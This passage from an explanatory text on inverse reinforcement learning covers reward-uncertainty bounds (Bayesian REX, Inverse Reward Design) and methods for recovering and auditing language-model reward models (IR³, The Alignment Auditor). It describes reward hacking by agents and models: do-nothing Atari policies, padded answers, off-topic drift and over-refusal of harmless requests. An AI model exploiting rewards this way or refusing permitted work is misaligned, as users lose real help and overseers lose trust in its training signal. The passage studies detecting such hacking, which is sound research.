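An algorithm can't score every possible reward, so it samples rewards from the posterior. It repeatedly proposes a small random change to the current reward, and is more likely to accept the change if it makes the reward more probable. Each proposed reward has its own Q*, so the algorithm has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every proposal. For an Atari game, one sample would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor.

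### Lower bounds from ranked demonstrations

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, removed this cost by using demonstrations of varying quality, ranked from worst to best. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), asks only whether a reward gives the better demonstration in each pair a higher return. The likelihood has the Bradley–Terry form:

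$$P(\text{rankings} \mid w) = \prod_{i \text{ worse than } j} \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi_j}}{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi_i} + e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi_j}}$$

Φ_i is the sum of each feature over demonstration i, and w is the vector of reward weights. A neural network first learns 64 features from the demonstrations. The algorithm freezes these features and samples only the weights. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs, and a laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

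Evaluating a policy takes just as little compute. Its return under any sampled reward is w · Φ_π, where Φ_π is its average feature total, so one set of trial runs is enough for all the samples. Brown and colleagues take the 5th percentile of the resulting returns. According to the posterior, there is a 95 percent chance that the policy's true return is at least that high.

Suppose every sampled reward gives quick delivery a return of 10, while covering the dirt earns 20 under 90 percent of the samples and −50 under the rest. Covering has the higher average, 13, but its lower bound is −50.

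Brown and colleagues tested the bound on Atari games, using the game score to rank the demonstrations. They evaluated policies trained on the game score for different lengths of time and a policy that does nothing. In some games, doing nothing keeps the agent alive until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps, so this policy could exploit any reward function that gives a small positive reward at each step.

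| Game and policy | Average predicted return | Lower bound | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best of four trained policies | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best of four trained policies | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
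| Seaquest, best of four trained policies | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the check worked as intended. Doing nothing had the highest average of the policies tested, but its lower bound was far below that of the worst trained policy. The warning was weaker in Breakout, where the lower bound was 1.0 for doing nothing and 0.5 for the least trained policy, which did score points.

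Breakout also produced a false alarm. The best policy by far had the worst bound, probably because the best demonstration scored only 32 and this policy did things that no demonstration showed. The bound measures unfamiliarity as well as bad behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who froze a reward in order to outperform the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues then added to the ranked demonstrations one episode from this policy and one from the policy that does nothing. The good policy's bound rose to 289.1 and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5. But someone had to judge which new episode was better in order to rank them, and in this case the game score was used.

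In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of a policy trained on the game score with those of a policy trained on a Bayesian REX reward. The policy trained on the game score earned 2,135 points and had a bound of 19.5, while the policy trained on the learned reward earned 649 points and had a bound of 38.1. The learned reward came from the same posterior used to compute the bound, so the policy trained on it had probably found behaviour that scores too highly under most of the reward functions sampled from that posterior.

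### Treating a reward as evidence

An engineer who has only one frozen reward, without the alternatives that would fit, can still recover some of the lost uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward that a designer has written by hand. They treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind, and as nothing more. They assume that a designer with true weights w* is more likely to write weights w̃ if those weights lead to good behaviour in the training environment M:

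$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^*\!\cdot\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, M)\big]\Big)$$

Here ξ is an episode of the agent's behaviour and φ(ξ) gives its feature totals. One way to approximate the posterior is to optimise an agent for the written reward in the training environment, treat its behaviour as demonstrations, and apply maximum entropy IRL to them. The same procedure would work with a frozen recovered reward in place of the written one.

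*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a robot whose designer tested it on grass and dirt but forgot about lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior includes reward functions that penalise lava and others that favour it. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes 5 steps and crosses two lava cells, while a detour around the lava takes 9 steps. The detour is better if the penalty for each lava cell is more than 2.

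| Weight on each lava cell | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| +10 | 35 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |

These numbers are invented. A robot drives through the lava if it maximises the written reward, which gives lava a weight of 0, or the average of all three rewards. Sampling many rewards therefore doesn't by itself make a policy cautious, because planning on the average return is the same as planning on one average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead plan for the worst sampled reward, which sends the robot around the lava.

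Their agent reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each type of terrain. It also handled a simple version of reward hacking, in which two sensors agreed throughout training but one of them later read lava as the target. The agent went to the target that both sensors recognised. Avoiding lava was much harder when the designer had first trained a classifier on the known terrains and defined the reward on its output, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

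Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It also depends on each reward's arbitrary zero point. Suppose route A earns 10 and 0 under two sampled rewards and route B earns 5 and 1. Worst-case planning picks B. Adding 100 to every route under the second reward doesn't change how that reward ranks the routes, but the worst returns are now 10 for A and 5 for B, so worst-case planning picks A. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, measuring returns relative to the average behaviour in training worked best, though they expect the right choice to vary.

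### Errors that every sample shares

In Seaquest, the lower bound failed. Doing nothing scored zero but had a bound of 842.5, more than 30 times that of the best trained policy. Both had an average predicted return of about 0.025 per step, but episodes of doing nothing lasted 44 times as long. At least 95 percent of the sampled rewards gave doing nothing a positive return, so they shared the same error even though their weights differed.

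Adding one ranked episode of doing nothing lowered its bound to −578.2. This repair is easy, but only for someone who already suspects that exploit.

Missing features cause a worse version of this problem. If two kinds of behaviour have the same feature totals Φ, then w · Φ is the same for both, whatever w is. If a cleaning robot's only feature were Osei's sensor reading, which barely separates covering the dirt from delivering it, even a million samples would give the two policies nearly identical bounds. A wrong behavioural model can do similar damage, because the likelihood of every sample depends on it. Brown and colleagues say their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the rankings are accurate and the sampling has run long enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly need a prior that includes a reward close to the true one, and they assume that the designer's errors aren't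 systematic.

Reward samples that have less in common can help. Brown and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five separately trained networks, which predicted the lowest average return for a policy of doing nothing in all five games, including Seaquest. But in Breakout, the ensemble rated two policies that scored about 400 points far below one that scored 1.8.

### Reconstructing a language model's training goals

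Inspecting a learned reward can reveal an error that all the samples share, if someone can understand the reward. Most recent work of this kind concerns language models, which developers train with a reward model that outsiders usually can't see. IRL offers a way to estimate that reward model from the language model's answers.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, in *Insights from the Inverse*. They first trained each model to be less toxic, using a known toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave text from before and after this training to an IRL algorithm, which searched for a reward that scored the later text higher by a clear margin. The recovered rewards correctly classified 84 percent of test sentences for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one.

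The algorithm produced a new reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Several had similar accuracy but differed greatly from one another in the scores they gave toxic and non-toxic sentences. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength, because users can choose a reward that suits their priorities. Some of the differences don't affect how answers are ranked, but a reward's scale can matter in later training. Doubling a reward has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, so two rewards that classify sentences identically can change a model's behavior by very different amounts.

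They also retrained each model on its recovered reward. This cut the smaller model's measured probability of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent after the original training. The larger model's probability fell only from 23.7 to 22.3 percent, but the original training had lowered it only to 22.2, so there was little improvement to reproduce. When the original training had gone badly, retraining the smaller model on the recovered reward made it more toxic than before, at 16.5 percent.

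Two papers by some of the same researchers followed in 2025. In one, *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) put extra weight on pairs of answers that the recovered reward scored in the wrong order or almost equally. Retraining on the resulting reward reduced toxicity to about 6 percent, compared with 9 percent for standard IRL and 4 percent for the true reward.

Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter requirements on these pairs shrink the set of rewards that fit. That doesn't guarantee a better reward, because the smaller set may leave out the true one. If the trained model gave the worse answer in some pair, the method would push harder for a reward that scores that answer higher. In their experiments, when the method found the difficult pairs without outside labels, the resulting rewards classified text better than those from standard IRL but were further from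 the true reward, with STARC distances of 0.82 and 0.85 against 0.69 and 0.71. They write that this version had the lowest distance, but their table shows the opposite. They add that their categories of failure don't yet cover reward hacking.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied Bayesian IRL to the same problem. Their reward is a weighted sum of the language model's frozen text features. They split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next, so the range of plausible weights kept narrowing.

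They then trained a model on the average reward from each round. The round 1 reward led to reward hacking, with the model avoiding toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent answers and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The exploitable reward came from a posterior that was still wide, as one would hope if width is to serve as a warning sign. But the later rewards were also learned from more data, and training on the average discards the uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more cautious reward would have prevented the hacking in round 1.

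Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about an answer's reward and the answer's distance from the training data. This is less impressive than it sounds. When a reward is a weighted sum of features, the variance of an answer's score is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \phi_i(o)^2$$

where φ_i(o) is the value of feature i for answer o, measured from its average in the training data, and σ_i is the uncertainty about its weight. The variance therefore grows with distance almost by construction. It is a useful alarm for unusual text, but it doesn't detect errors in ordinary text. A narrowing posterior has a similar limit. It shows that the data determine the weights more and more precisely, and the weights could still be the best available fit to the wrong kind of reward.

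### Contrasting a trained model with its baseline

*IR³*, the method mentioned earlier that recovered a reward from an expert language model, uses a neural network instead of a weighted sum of fixed features. Its starting point is the tilting formula described earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. If π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning and π_E the model after it, then, with the reward R measured in units of the penalty,

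$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1 and would require a sum over every possible answer, which is impossible to compute. The method avoids it with a guessing game. It mixes one answer from the trained model with K answers from the baseline, and asks which one came from the trained model. The probability of the whole set, if answer i is the one, is

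$$\pi_E(y_i \mid x)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_0(y_j \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{Z(x)}\prod_{j}\pi_0(y_j \mid x)$$

Only e^{R(x, y_i)} depends on i. Everything else cancels when we compare the candidates, which leaves

$$P(i \mid y_0,\dots,y_K) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

Training the network to guess correctly therefore fits the reward without computing Z(x). Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt wouldn't change the guesses, so training determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. This constant doesn't affect which answer is best.

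The tests used experts trained on five known reward models, so each recovered reward could be compared with the original. A language model also judged answers from policies retrained on the recovered rewards against the experts' answers. A win rate of 50 percent means the two are equally good.

| Original reward model | Rank correlation with the recovered reward | Win rate of the retrained policy |
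|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 45.8% |

The introduction to *IR³* gives a correlation of at least 0.89 for every model and win rates within 2 points of 50 percent. The detailed results are somewhat weaker, especially for ArmoRM-8B, but still show that the method recovers most of what the expert was trained to do.

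### A faithful reward includes the demonstrator's hacks

A recovered reward that closely matches the original shares the original's flaws. Suppose the original reward overrated long answers, and training raised the share of padded answers from 20 to 60 percent. By the formula above, the recovered reward for a padded answer is log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 and for a concise answer is log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69, regardless of what users prefer. Training the baseline on this reward with the same KL penalty again produces 60 percent padded answers, and halving the penalty raises that share to 90 percent.

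A high correlation with the reward that trained the demonstrator is good evidence that an IRL method works, but not that the learned reward is safe to optimise. If the demonstrator is the CoastRunners boat circling the lagoon, the method should learn a reward for circling the lagoon. The same is true to a lesser extent of human experts, because IRL also treats their habits and shortcuts as evidence of what they want. This helps an auditor, who is looking for such hacks, but anyone who plans to train on the reward has to find and remove them.

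### Splitting the reward into features

When a reward is a short program, as in GRACE, a person can simply read it. A neural network first has to be translated into something readable. *IR³* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the reward network's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The last layer of the reward network is linear, so the reward splits into a sum:

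$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

f_i is how active feature i is, and ω_i is how much the reward pays for it. The method then takes a set of answers already known to be hacked, and finds the features that contribute unusually much to their scores:

$$H_i = \frac{\text{average of } \omega_i f_i \text{ on hacked answers} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's contribution to ordinary answers. *IR³* flags a feature if it raises the reward of hacked answers and H_i is above 2. For example, suppose a feature for restating the question usually contributes 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and contributes 0.6 on hacked answers. Its H is 4, so the method flags it. A helpfulness feature that rises from 2.0 to 2.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, contributes much more to the score but has an H of only 0.6.

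For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19, including stock refusal phrases and hedging. A language model wrote these descriptions from the text that most activated each feature, so they are only plausible labels.

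The total contribution of the flagged features also serves as a detector for hacked answers:

| Kind of hacking | AUROC, flagged features | AUROC, the reward that trained the model | AUROC, simple rule for that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated over-optimisation | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Overlong answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

AUROC is the same measure as the Auditor's AUC.

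Penalising the flagged features in the reward gives better evidence that they matter. Further training with this penalty cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. If the features had only been correlated with the hacking, penalising them would probably not have helped this much.

All of this depends on someone supplying 100 to 500 hacked answers at the start. If padding is the only exploit in those answers, a feature that rewards flattery may look normal on them and stay in the part of the reward that the method treats as clean. Training on that part could then increase flattery. An adversarial search could find exploits nobody had thought of, but someone would still have to judge that the answers were bad, because a recovered reward can't be used to check itself.
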